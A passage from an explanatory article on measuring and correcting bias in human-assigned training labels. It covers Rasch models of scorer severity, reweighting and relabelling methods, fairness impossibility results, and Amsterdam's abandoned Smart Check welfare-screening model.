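The study's main results are about the scorers. People who said they trust their feelings when making decisions gave higher scores in both countries, and so did people who try to find the best possible option instead of a good-enough one. Scorers who believed in the superiority of their own culture also gave higher scores, which the researchers hadn't expected. In India, supporters of women's rights gave lower scores. The data is somewhat unreliable, since only 317 of the 1,133 Indian participants passed the survey firm's attention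 checks. However, Teodorescu and colleagues report that the results were the same for those who passed and those who failed.

These are differences in severity, and as with strict essay markers, they bias the labels only if some group gets more than its share of strict or generous scorers. Americans with strong patriotic feelings gave the Indian applicants lower scores, which is the finding that looks most like prejudice. But since there were no American applicants, we can't tell whether these scorers were harder on Indians or on everybody.

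### Using a small set of trusted labels

Some organisations can get labels they trust for a few cases, for example from a panel of senior recruiters with plenty of time. They can then check a scorer's bias by having the scorer judge those cases too, unless the scorer has left the firm or made the original decisions under time pressure that a test wouldn't reproduce. Dong and colleagues offer a way to estimate the bias of such scorers, even if they never saw any of the trusted cases. The method relies on models copying the bias in their labels.

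The procedure starts by training a separate model on each person's past decisions, so that there is one imitation of each scorer. An imitation can add bias of its own, as when a yes-or-no model turns a partial bias into rejection of a whole group. To counter this, Dong and colleagues adjust each model's cutoff for a "yes" separately for each group. They fix the ratio between the model's recall (the share of the scorer's yeses that the model also accepts) and its precision (the share of the model's yeses that the scorer also accepted). When you divide one by the other, the shared yeses cancel:

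$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{number of yeses from the model}}{\text{number of yeses from the scorer}}$$

If the ratio is 1 for both sexes, the imitation accepts as many women and as many men as the real manager did. The adjusted models then judge the trusted cases, and the estimated bias is the difference in how often they accept qualified people from each group:

$$\text{gap} = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = 1, \text{woman}) - P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = 1, \text{man})$$

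Here $Y$ is the trusted label and $\hat{Y}$ is the imitation's decision. Suppose the panel found 50 qualified women and 50 qualified men, and the imitation of one manager accepts 35 of the women and 45 of the men. The gap is 70% − 90%, or −20 percentage points. With so few people, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the team could be fairly sure that this manager is biased but very unsure of the size of the bias.

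In their own experiments, Dong and colleagues found that the method did as well as the alternatives or better. Their proof that it works assumes that the model has the right mathematical form to describe how the person decides, and that everybody's cases come from the same population. A manager who hires only for the warehouse would violate the second assumption. The first would probably fail for someone who reacts to an accent that isn't in the records, because the model would have no data from which to learn that reaction.

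The result also depends heavily on the panel. Dong and colleagues reject the common practice of treating the average of many ordinary scorers' ratings as the truth, because stereotypes can be widespread among the people being assessed. A panel with more time and expertise is likely to be a better standard. But if its members share the managers' prejudice, the gap between the two groups' scores will be near zero even though both are biased.

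### The many-facet Rasch model

School testing organisations have dealt with strict and lenient markers for decades. A common tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989. It treats each mark as the joint result of the work, the question, the scorer and the scale, and estimates a number for each. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard form:

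$$\log \frac{P(\text{grade } k)}{P(\text{grade } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \lambda_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more likely scorer $j$ is to give essay $n$ a grade of $k$ than a grade of $k-1$ on question $i$. On the right, $\theta_n$ is the quality of the essay, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the question, $\lambda_j$ is the severity of the scorer, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for grade $k$, meaning how hard it is to move up from grade $k-1$ to grade $k$. All four are on the same scale, in units called logits.

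Take a single question with difficulty 0 and three grades, 0, 1 and 2. The threshold for a 1 is −1 and the threshold for a 2 is +1. An essay of quality 1 goes to an ordinary scorer with severity 0 and to a strict one with severity 1. For the ordinary scorer, the log-odds of a 1 over a 0 are 1 − 0 − 0 − (−1) = 2, and those of a 2 over a 1 are 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. For the strict scorer, both figures are one lower. Turned into probabilities, this gives:

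| Scorer | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6% | 47% | 47% | 1.4 |
| Strict | 21% | 58% | 21% | 1.0 |

Strictness lowers this essay's grade by 0.4 on average. It would lower the grade of an outstanding essay of quality 4 by less than 0.1, because both scorers would nearly always give the top grade. That's one reason to use the model instead of adding a fixed number of points to every grade the strict scorer gives.

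Now suppose two schools, Northfield and Southfield, each send in 100 essays, all of quality 1. The strict scorer lives near Northfield and marks 90 of its essays and only 10 of Southfield's. The ordinary scorer marks the rest. Northfield's essays average 1.04 and Southfield's average 1.36, although they are equally good. A scoring model trained on these grades could learn the difference.

To adjust for a scorer's strictness, the team has to know how strict the scorer is. They can't tell from the grades so far, because each essay was graded by only one person. A scorer who gave low grades may be strict or may have happened to get weaker essays. In the formula, you can add any amount to the scorer's severity and the same amount to the quality of every essay that person marked, and the predicted grades don't change.

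Shared essays break the tie. If both people mark the same 100 essays, look at the cases where they land one grade apart. The odds that the strict scorer gave the lower of the two grades are

$$\frac{P(\text{strict gives } k-1)\, P(\text{ordinary gives } k)}{P(\text{strict gives } k)\, P(\text{ordinary gives } k-1)} = e^{\lambda_{\text{strict}} - \lambda_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

The essay's quality, the difficulty and the threshold cancel out, so it doesn't matter whether the shared essays are good or bad, or which school they came from. In the example, the strict scorer would give about 37 of the essays one grade lower than the other scorer does, and about 14 one grade higher. The natural logarithm of 37/14 is about 1, which is the true difference in severity.

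The team can then reinterpret every grade. A middling 1 from the ordinary scorer indicates an essay quality of 0, while a 1 from the strict scorer indicates a quality of 1. This adjustment restores the points Northfield lost, and the team uses the adjusted qualities as training labels.

A model can compare two scorers who share no essays if other scorers link them. If Ann shares some essays with Bob, and Bob shares some with Carol, the model can compare Ann with Carol. If the scorers form two groups with no shared essays between them, the model can't compare the groups, however many essays each one marks. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) suggests three to five scorers per case as well as overlap between scorers. For a very large dataset, a small set of shared cases can be enough. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026)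 describes a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated for hate speech. Its creators built the measurement scale on 70 of those comments, each with more than 200 sets of ratings.

The thresholds can also reveal a broken scale. Moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" should be harder than moving from "neutral" to "agree". In the hate speech survey, the thresholds for human scorers weren't working properly on the question about genocide, so the survey's makers cut its five answers to two. Checking agreement between scorers might not have revealed the problem. When Sachdeva and Boudol gave the survey to nine AI models, the models agreed well on a question about violence even though its thresholds were out of order.

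The basic model gives each scorer one severity for the whole job, but a scorer might get stricter as the week goes on, and then the pupils whose essays are marked last get lower scores than they should. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* lets severity vary from day to day. In a test of the method, ten people marked 134 student essays over four days, in an order randomised for each scorer. Five more scorers were told to be biased, for example by getting a little harsher every day. Randomising the order is a simple precaution even for a team that never fits such a model, since it keeps the drift from always affecting the same pupils.

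### Training on the adjusted scores

Uto and Okano tested whether all this helps a scoring model. They recruited 38 people on Mechanical Turk to mark 1,805 English essays by American pupils in grades 7 to 10 on a five-category scale. According to *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, which reuses the data, each person marked about 195 essays without training, each essay got about four marks, and a planned pattern of shared essays linked the scorers. The correlation between a scorer's marks and the essays' original scores averaged 0.70, but ranged from 0.37 to 0.81 across scorers.

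Uto and Okano used a relative of the Rasch model that also estimates how consistent each scorer is. They imitated a project that has only one mark per essay by randomly picking one of the available marks for each essay, and repeated this to make ten versions of the training data. They trained essay-scoring models on the raw marks and on the adjusted ones, then compared the scores that each essay received across the ten versions. The scores varied less with adjusted marks for every type of neural network they tried, so the final model depended less on which scorer had marked each essay.

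That benefit is real but limited, because the experiment measured stability, and a model can be stable and still unfair. The setup also slightly favored the method, because the severity estimates came from the full data, which had about four marks per essay. A team with only one mark per essay couldn't have estimated severity nearly as well.

*Neural Networks or Linguistic Features?*, a later comparison of essay-scoring methods, adopts Uto and Okano's approach but corrects only for markers' severity. To keep the model simple, it leaves out their consistency and their tendency to score near the middle of the scale. Correcting training labels may face fewer legal obstacles than correcting exam results, because it doesn't change anybody's official grade. *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* presents a model that could adjust pupils' final grades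 for their markers' bias, but adds that legal obstacles make this unlikely to happen.

The same tools apply to ratings of AI systems. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed news-summary ratings collected by OpenAI. Fifteen trained scorers had rated summaries of 639 articles from 1 to 7 on coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models, but also human writers and the first three sentences of each article. On the 371 summaries with two scorers, agreement was modest, with quadratic weighted kappa ranging from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Three scorers were mostly strict and three others were consistently lenient. One strict scorer, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale.

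T5, which had learned from example summaries, had the highest raw average among the language models, and a model that OpenAI had trained with human feedback came third. After the adjustment, the OpenAI model and a smaller one trained in a similar way took the top two places, ahead of T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked good only because lenient people scored them.

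There are reasons to doubt that severity explains such a striking change. Most of the scorers rated all 19 summaries of any article they took on, so a strict scorer would have lowered all 19 sources by similar amounts, which shouldn't change the order much. The researchers also had to fit a separate Rasch model for each source because they couldn't estimate a joint model. Each model sets its own zero point, so a ranking across the 19 models depends partly on where those zeros fall. Nobody has an independent measure of the summaries' quality that could show which ranking is right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the results a proof of concept, and their evidence that the scorers differed is much stronger than their evidence about which system was best.

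### Leaving out suspect labels

The Rasch model needs overlapping scorers, and many datasets don't have them. Amorim and colleagues had 1,840 essays from a Brazilian national exam, each with a mark from one person and a comment explaining it. Since they couldn't compare scorers, they looked for comments that suggested bias. A linguist compiled lists of Portuguese expressions that suggest subjective judgement, such as words for regret or strong emphasis. The researchers measured how close each comment was to each of five such lists, which gave every comment five numbers.

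They then grouped the essays by how far the human mark was from an automatic one, and worked out the typical profile of each group. They treated the essays whose comments were furthest from their group's profile as the most suspect, and removed 10 to 50 percent of the training essays on this basis.

Whether this helped depended on which marks were used for testing. Against ordinary marks, kappa for the best of their five models fell from 0.446 to 0.386 after they removed 30 percent of the essays from the training set. They had also set aside 50 essays marked by three linguists with doctorates, who had unlimited time and instructions to be impartial. Against those marks, the same removal raised kappa from 0.521 to 0.571. Removing half of the essays raised it only to 0.560, presumably because the training set was getting too small or because accurate marks were being removed along with biased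 ones.

The test had only fifty essays, and the researchers had kept only those on which the three experts gave similar marks, so they may have been easier to score than most. Still, removing data at random would normally make a model worse on both tests, so the improvement against the expert marks suggests that the method did find some bad labels. A team that cleaned its labels this way but had only the ordinary marks to test against would have seen its results get worse and abandoned the method.

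Amorim and colleagues treated subjective marking in general as the bias to remove, and they didn't test whether removing it helped any group of pupils. Their method will keep the marks of prejudiced scorers who write measured comments.

### A bias that every scorer shares

The Rasch model has a more basic blind spot. Suppose that every scorer takes the same amount, $b$, off essays by girls. With $G_n$ equal to 1 for a girl's essay and 0 for a boy's, the grades follow

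$$\log \frac{P(\text{grade } k)}{P(\text{grade } k-1)} = (\theta_n - bG_n) - \delta_i - \lambda_j - \tau_k$$

The part in brackets depends only on the essay, so the model treats all of it as the essay's quality. The model fits perfectly, the scorers look equally severe, and every girl's adjusted score is too low by $b$. More shared essays wouldn't help, since all the scorers agree on them.

A team can extend the model by giving each scorer a separate severity for each group. Sachdeva and Boudol do something similar to check whether AI scorers treat comments about some identity groups differently. The extended model can detect a scorer who is harder on girls than the other scorers are, which the basic model misses, but it still only compares scorers with one another. Suppose three scorers take 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 logits off girls' essays. The model can recover only the differences between them.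 If the team treats the average scorer as fair, the estimated biases are −0.3, 0 and +0.3, so the first scorer appears to favour girls despite marking them down by 0.2. After the correction, all three sets of marks are still 0.5 logits too low for girls.

Finding the missing 0.5 requires another comparison. A name test can measure the part caused by names, because it compares two copies of the same essay and works even if none of the scorers is fair.

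## Reweighting the training data by group

A name test needs scorers who can mark fresh copies of the work. A firm training a model on ten years of hiring decisions may have lost touch with the managers and kept no record of the interviews, so that it has only a table of applicants with a "yes" or "no" for each. Reweighting suits this situation because it keeps every label and makes some examples count more than others in training. It adds no new information about any applicant, so the correction has to come from an assumption about what fair labels would look like.

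### One weight for each group and label

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe the standard method, which gives each training example the weight

$$w = \frac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group and label})}$$

The numerator is how common this combination of group and label would be if the two were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is.

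Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants have a "yes" label. Half the applicants are men and half the labels are "yes", so if gender and label were unrelated, men with a "yes" would make up 25% of all applicants. They actually make up 30% (60 of 200), so each of them gets a weight of 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83.

| Applicants | Number | Actual share | Share with no link | Weight | Weighted number |
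|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, yes | 60 | 30% | 25% | 0.83 | 50 |
| Men, no | 40 | 20% | 25% | 1.25 | 50 |
| Women, yes | 40 | 20% | 25% | 1.25 | 50 |
| Women, no | 60 | 30% | 25% | 0.83 | 50 |

The training algorithm multiplies each example's error by its weight before adding the errors up. Suppose half of the men with a certain kind of CV are labelled "yes". After weighting, "yes" labels make up 0.83/(0.83 + 1.25), or 40%, of these men's total weight. For women with the same kind of CV, half of whom are also labelled "yes", the share is 60%.

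*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) points out that a dataset with two groups and a yes-or-no label has only four different weights, however many people are in it. A qualified woman whom a prejudiced manager turned down gets the same weight, 0.83, as a woman who couldn't have done the job, because the method corrects the totals without identifying which labels were wrong.

Relabelling tries to pick out which individual labels to change. In Kamiran and Calders' version, which they call massaging, a model ranks the applicants by how likely they are to have a "yes". The team then gives a "yes" to the highest-ranked women who were turned down and a "no" to the lowest-ranked men who were accepted, until the two groups' acceptance rates match. The number of swaps is the gap in rates times the two group sizes, divided by the total number of applicants. Here that is 0.2 × 100 × 100/200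 = 10, so ten women gain a "yes" and ten men lose one. But the ranking comes from a model trained on the suspect labels, so if managers disliked graduates of women's colleges, those graduates rank low and keep their "no".

Sengamedu and Pham (2023), in *FAIRLABEL*, take the favoured group's labels as the standard. In the hiring example, they would train a model on only the men, run it on the women, and change a woman's "no" to "yes" wherever the model predicts "yes". On synthetic data in which they had corrupted some of the known labels, the method restored 86.7% of the corrupted labels, compared with 71.9% for a model trained on everyone. It also changed slightly more correct labels than that model did. Group membership had no effect on the true labels in this data, so a model trained on one group was sure to suit the other.

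Changing labels may also carry a legal risk. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) cite a legal analysis suggesting that changing labels could count as training on falsified data, and they give this as a reason to reweight the data instead.

### When the gap between groups is real

The four weights treat the whole gap between the groups' labels as bias. If the gap is real, the method adds errors to data that had none. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage in 3,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 people each, all with accurate labels. In one setup, 13.5% of the minority group and 10% of the majority had a condition, and the minority made up a fifth of the data. A standard model missed 30.7% of the minority's cases without the weights and 36.8% with them, or 82 more missed cases for every 10,000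 people in the minority.

The weighted model looked better by the usual fairness checks. The gap between the groups' miss rates shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points. About three-quarters of that reduction came from missing more of the minority's cases, and the rest from missing fewer of the majority's. Overall accuracy moved by less than 0.1 points, so a team that looked only at accuracy and the gap would not have noticed the harm to the minority. The minority's miss rate rose with all six types of model that Ionescu and colleagues tried.

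Small groups suffer most because of where the weights pull the predictions. For a logistic regression that includes the group as an input, reweighting shifts the log-odds of everyone in group $g$ by

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1) - \text{logit}\,P(Y=1 \mid G=g)$$

where the logit of a probability $p$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$. This moves each group towards the overall rate, and the overall rate is always closest to that of the largest group. In the simulation it was 10.7%, so the minority had much further to move.

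Ionescu and colleagues use postnatal depression to show that reweighting can help or harm. If a minority group really has more cases and doctors record them all, reweighting lowers the group's predicted risk and the model misses more mothers who need care. If the group has more cases but doctors seldom screen its members, the recorded rate is low and reweighting raises the predictions towards the true rate. The weights depend only on the recorded rates, so the team needs outside evidence to know which situation it is in, such as a survey that screens a random sample of mothers from both groups.

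The assumption of equal rates across groups is easier to defend when the groups are sets of cases handled by different scorers. Kamiran and Calders give the example of a hospital survey in which the interviewer for the Eindhoven area diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others do, so patients there look unusually anxious. If there is no reason to expect real differences between areas, equal rates are a sensible guess. If the survey's organisers had assigned patients to interviewers at random, there would be a stronger reason to expect equal rates.

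### Choosing a fairness condition in advance

Jiang and Nachum make the assumption an explicit part of their method. They suppose that true labels exist and that these satisfy a fairness condition, which the team chooses before training. The main candidates are:

- *Demographic parity*: the same share of each group gets a "yes".
- *Equal opportunity*: the same share of the people who deserve a "yes" gets one in each group.
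- *Equalised odds*: equal opportunity, plus the same share of undeserving people getting a "yes".

Their second assumption is about the scorers, who try to be accurate but lean against some group. Formally, the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as they can be while containing a given amount of unfairness. From this Jiang and Nachum derive

$$y_{\text{true}}(y \mid x) \propto y_{\text{bias}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda c(x,y)}$$

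Here $y_{\text{bias}}(y \mid x)$ is the chance that a person with features $x$ has the recorded label $y$, and $y_{\text{true}}$ is the same chance for the true label. The function $c$ expresses the fairness condition, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the bias. Under demographic parity, the formula means that the scorers multiplied the odds of a "yes" by the same factor for everyone in a group. If they divided women's odds by 1.5, a woman with a true 50% chance of a "yes" had a 40% chance of a recorded "yes", and one with a true 90% chance had an 86% chance. Scorers who were hard on mothers and fair to other women would break this assumption.

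Nobody knows $\lambda$ in advance, so the algorithm searches for it. It trains a model with equal weights and compares each group's rate of "yes" predictions with the overall rate. If the women's rate is lower, the algorithm raises their $\lambda$, gives women labeled "yes" the weight $e^\lambda/(1+e^\lambda)$ and women labeled "no" the weight $1/(1+e^\lambda)$, and trains again. It repeats this until the rates match. With the 200 applicants above and no other information about them, the women's weights would end at 0.6 and 0.4, the same ratio as 1.25 to 0.83, so the two methods agree in this simple case. With real features they can differ, because Kamiran and Calders' weights balance the labels, while Jiang and Nachum's balance the model's predictions. In Ionescu and colleagues' simulations, balancing the labels only about halved the gap in predictions.

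Jiang and Nachum prove that if the assumptions hold, training on the weighted labels is equivalent to training on the true ones, except that some kinds of people count for more than others. They tested this on images of handwritten digits. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2", then ran the algorithm with the constraint that a tenth of the images should be 2s. A model trained on the corrupted labels got 88.2% of new images right, the reweighted model got 96.2%, and a model trained on the original labels got 97.9%.

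That recovery is impressive, but the algorithm had been given the correct rate, which nobody can supply in hiring or welfare. Even a team that is sure the true rates are equal may not know what the shared rate is. If managers marked women down and judged men correctly, both rates in the example should be 60%, and a model trained with weights that bring both to 50% would deny a "yes" to some men who deserved it.

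Jiang and Nachum also ran their method on five standard datasets under four fairness conditions. It came closer to satisfying the chosen condition than the alternatives in 15 of the 20 comparisons. On a dataset of crime rates in American communities, imposing demographic parity raised the error rate from 12% to 30%. Errors here are disagreements with the recorded labels, which might be biased, so the increase doesn't show whether the model got better or worse.

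The choice of condition can decide whether the correction works. Blum and Stangl prove that, in their model of hiring, requiring equal opportunity recovers the best rule from biased labels, and they report very different behaviour for equalised odds. To see why equal opportunity can work, suppose each sex has 100 good candidates and 100 poor ones, and the best rule accepts 80 of the good and 20 of the poor. A manager then labels 25 of the good women, chosen at random, as poor. The best rule accepts 60 of the 75 women still labelled good, which is 80%, the same as for the men. It therefore passes the equal opportunity test even on the biased labels, while a rule that rejects every woman fails.

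Equalised odds also requires equal acceptance rates among men and women labelled "no". Of the 125 women who now have that label, the best rule accepts 20 who are poor and 20 who are good but mislabelled. That is 32%, compared with 20% of the men labelled "no". The best rule therefore fails the requirement, and a team that insisted on equalised odds would replace it with a worse one.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

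The best-documented attempt to use reweighting on real decisions comes from Amsterdam. Caseworkers there read each application for welfare and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and be fairer than the caseworkers.

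The newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, and the city ran tests on the confidential data for the newsroom. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 features and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The features did not include gender, nationality or age. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) lists some of the 15, such as earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file.

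The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so the labels covered only people whom someone had already decided to investigate. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they normally dealt with. The label was also a human judgement, and the city admitted that its staff could interpret it subjectively. It did not mean that a person had committed fraud or even made an error. A city adviser told reporters that more than half of the investigations into applications found no wrongdoing.

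Before using the model on anyone, the city ran a "pre-pilot" on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. Selection can cause this kind of reversal when decision-makers investigate one group on weaker grounds, though with labels this subjective there are other possible causes.

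### Four ways to measure the same model

"Wrongly flagged" can mean several things, depending on whom you divide by. Lighthouse Reports published these rates for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
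| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the last because flags against them were more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the false positive share so that each group would have the same burden of needless investigations.

The table can also be used to work out what share of each group had the label "investigation worthy". Wrongly flagged people made up 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of Dutch applicants without the label. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that 53% of Dutch applicants lacked the label, so 47% had it. For non-Dutch applicants, the same calculation (17.68/43.88) gives 40% without the label and 60% with it.

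These rates can't describe ordinary applicants, of whom caseworkers flagged only a small fraction. They resemble the training data, where more than half the cases had the label. However, 17.68 is 1.29 times 13.70, which matches the 30% difference that Lighthouse Reports gives for the pre-pilot. If the figures come from the pre-pilot, then either its cases were very different from the normal mix of applications or the experts applied the label much more freely than caseworkers did. Either way, a 60% rate among non-Dutch applicants is weak evidence of how many non-Dutch applicants in Amsterdam have something wrong with their paperwork.

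### What the impossibility result rules out

A difference in base rates, such as 47% and 60%, limits how fair a model can be on several measures at once. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives this from an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

FPR is the false positive rate and $p$ is the group's base rate. PPV is the share of flags that are right, and FNR is the share of worthy cases that the model misses. For Amsterdam's non-Dutch applicants, $p/(1-p)$ is 1.48. Two-thirds of the flags were right, so the second factor is 0.5, and the model found 59% of the worthy cases. Multiplying the three gives an FPR of 44%, as in the table.

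Now suppose the model had done as well for Dutch applicants, with two-thirds of its flags right and 59% of worthy cases found. Only $p/(1-p)$ would differ, at 0.89, and the resulting false positive rate of 26% would be far from the other group's. In general, if base rates differ, two groups can't have the same PPV, false negative rate and false positive rate unless the flags are always right or always wrong.

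Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that give a probability. They set three conditions. The first is that scores match outcomes in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30%, for example, turn out positive. The second is that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same for people who turn out negative. All three can hold together only if the groups' base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

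Lighthouse Reports goes further. It compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. The theorems don't imply that. They rule out perfect equality on certain sets of measures, and a poor model can usually improve on all of them. Suppose group A has 60 worthy cases in 100 and group B has 50, and a team replaces a weak model with a strong one:

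| | Weak model: A | Weak model: B | Strong model: A | Strong model: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60% | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| Flags that are right | 60% | 67% | 90% | 90% |
| Worthy cases found | 60% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 60% | 20% | 15% | 10% |

Every gap shrinks, including the gap in false positive rates, which can't disappear but is now 5 points instead of 40. This is consistent with the approximate version of Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, which allows all three conditions to nearly hold when prediction is nearly perfect.

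Some measures don't conflict. With Amsterdam's base rates, a model could flag 30 people in every 100 from each group, 10 of them wrongly. The groups would then be equal on three of the four measures that Lighthouse Reports published, including the city's own, but would differ on the false positive rate (19% for Dutch and 25% for non-Dutch applicants) and on the share of worthy cases found.

All of this assumes the labels are correct. Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records from a Florida county in which 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. She warns that the records miss offenders whom the police never identify, and that the comparison may be misleading if the police catch one group more often. The base rates of 47% and 60% may be misleading for the same reason. If caseworkers applied the label more readily to non-Dutch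 applicants, the scorers caused part of the difference in base rates and part of the conflict between measures.

### The reweighted model in the pilot

The city reweighted its training data by nationality. Among the "investigation worthy" cases, it gave people with Western nationalities more weight and people with non-Western nationalities less, and it did the opposite among the other cases. These weights follow the same pattern as Kamiran and Calders' weights, except that "yes" is now the unfavorable label. The city didn't try to correct any other bias.

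On the earlier applications, reweighting made the false positive shares almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did a gap the city hadn't checked, between full-time parents and everyone else. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The Dutch government's public Algorithm Register still carries the city's optimistic description. Its *Researchworthiness* entry describes the model as treating groups more equally than staff do "on almost all sensitive characteristics", and now lists its status as "out of use".

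In 2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the register. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council he was stopping the pilot. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to using caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch citizens.

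### Why the bias may have reversed

The pilot shows that a model can pass a fairness test on one set of applications and fail the same test on the next. It doesn't show that reweighting caused the failure, because the model was already reweighted when it passed. The applicants and the conditions under which staff checked the flags both changed between the two tests.

The threshold explains the extra investigations fairly well. Smart Check learned from data in which about half the cases were worthy of investigation, so a score of 0.56 meant odds of about 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of ordinary applications are worthy, and worthy and unworthy cases otherwise look the same as in the training data, those odds fall to about 0.1 to 1, which means the model was flagging people with a 9% chance of being worthy. Reweighting couldn't have fixed this, since it leaves the overall share of each label unchanged.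 Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have solved the problem of too many flags, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

The fall in the share of cases worth investigating doesn't explain it either, and by itself should have had the opposite effect. Suppose the model looked fair, wrongly flagging the same share of each whole group, on data where 40% of non-Dutch and 53% of Dutch applicants were not worth investigating. Its false positive rate must then have been about a third higher for non-Dutch applicants. Among ordinary applicants, almost nobody is worth investigating, so the share of the whole group wrongly flagged is nearly the same as the false positive rate. If those rates had stayed the same, non-Dutch applicants would have been wrongly flagged about a third more often, but the city found that Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often.

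A more likely cause is a change in the applicants' features. Nationality wasn't an input, so the weights could lower the scores of non-Western applicants only through features that were more common among them, such as a certain housing history. If those features were linked to nationality differently in 2023, the correction would have affected the wrong people. This could also explain why full-time parents were disadvantaged by a correction unrelated to them. Ionescu and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that fairness corrections have less predictable effects when group membership isn't an input to the model. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) describes a related danger. When the population changes and labels exist only for selected cases, good overall results can hide poor results for the people whose labels are missing.

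The staff who checked the flags may also have contributed to the apparent bias. A flag counted as wrong if a staff member decided the application didn't deserve an investigation. If staff were more willing to clear women and Dutch citizens, a fair model would have looked biased against both groups.

The difference could also be due to chance. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. If women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of them, or about 98 women compared with 80 men. The margin of error on that difference of 2.2 percentage points is about 3 points either way, so it could easily be luck. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same 22% relative difference would be just large enough to be statistically significant. Comparisons between smaller groups, such as women with a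 non-Western nationality, would be even less certain.

To tell these explanations apart, the city would have needed experts to judge a random sample of the new applications, both flagged and unflagged, without seeing the applicant's name, nationality or model score.

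## Predicting an outcome instead of a human judgement

The corrections described so far keep a human score as the model's target and try to repair it. A team can instead train the model on something that later happened to the person, or that the person reports, such as repaying a loan, falling ill or being in pain. The scorers' prejudice then can't directly enter the labels. But an outcome is still a proxy, and the process that produces it can treat groups differently. In one study of American patients, an outcome seems to have revealed something that doctors' scores missed. In another, which shares two researchers with the first and also studied American patients, the outcome itself was the source of the bias.

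### Predicting pain from knee X-rays

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 using X-rays. According to Obermeyer, in *Algorithms Can Fight Bias*, the most common scale dates from 1957, and the original studies looked at coal miners in Lancashire without mentioning their race or sex. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade, and researchers have often concluded that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress. But the grade may also miss some kinds of damage, in which case a model trained to match it would miss them too. Obermeyer therefore describes the choice of target as one between learning from the radiologist and listening to the patient.

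He, Emma Pierson and three colleagues tried listening to the patient in a study published in 2021. They used X-rays of 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. Each person had answered a survey about how much each knee hurt during activities such as straightening it fully. The answers gave a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The researchers trained a neural network on 2,877 of these people and tested it on the other 1,295, of whom 16% were Black. The network minimised

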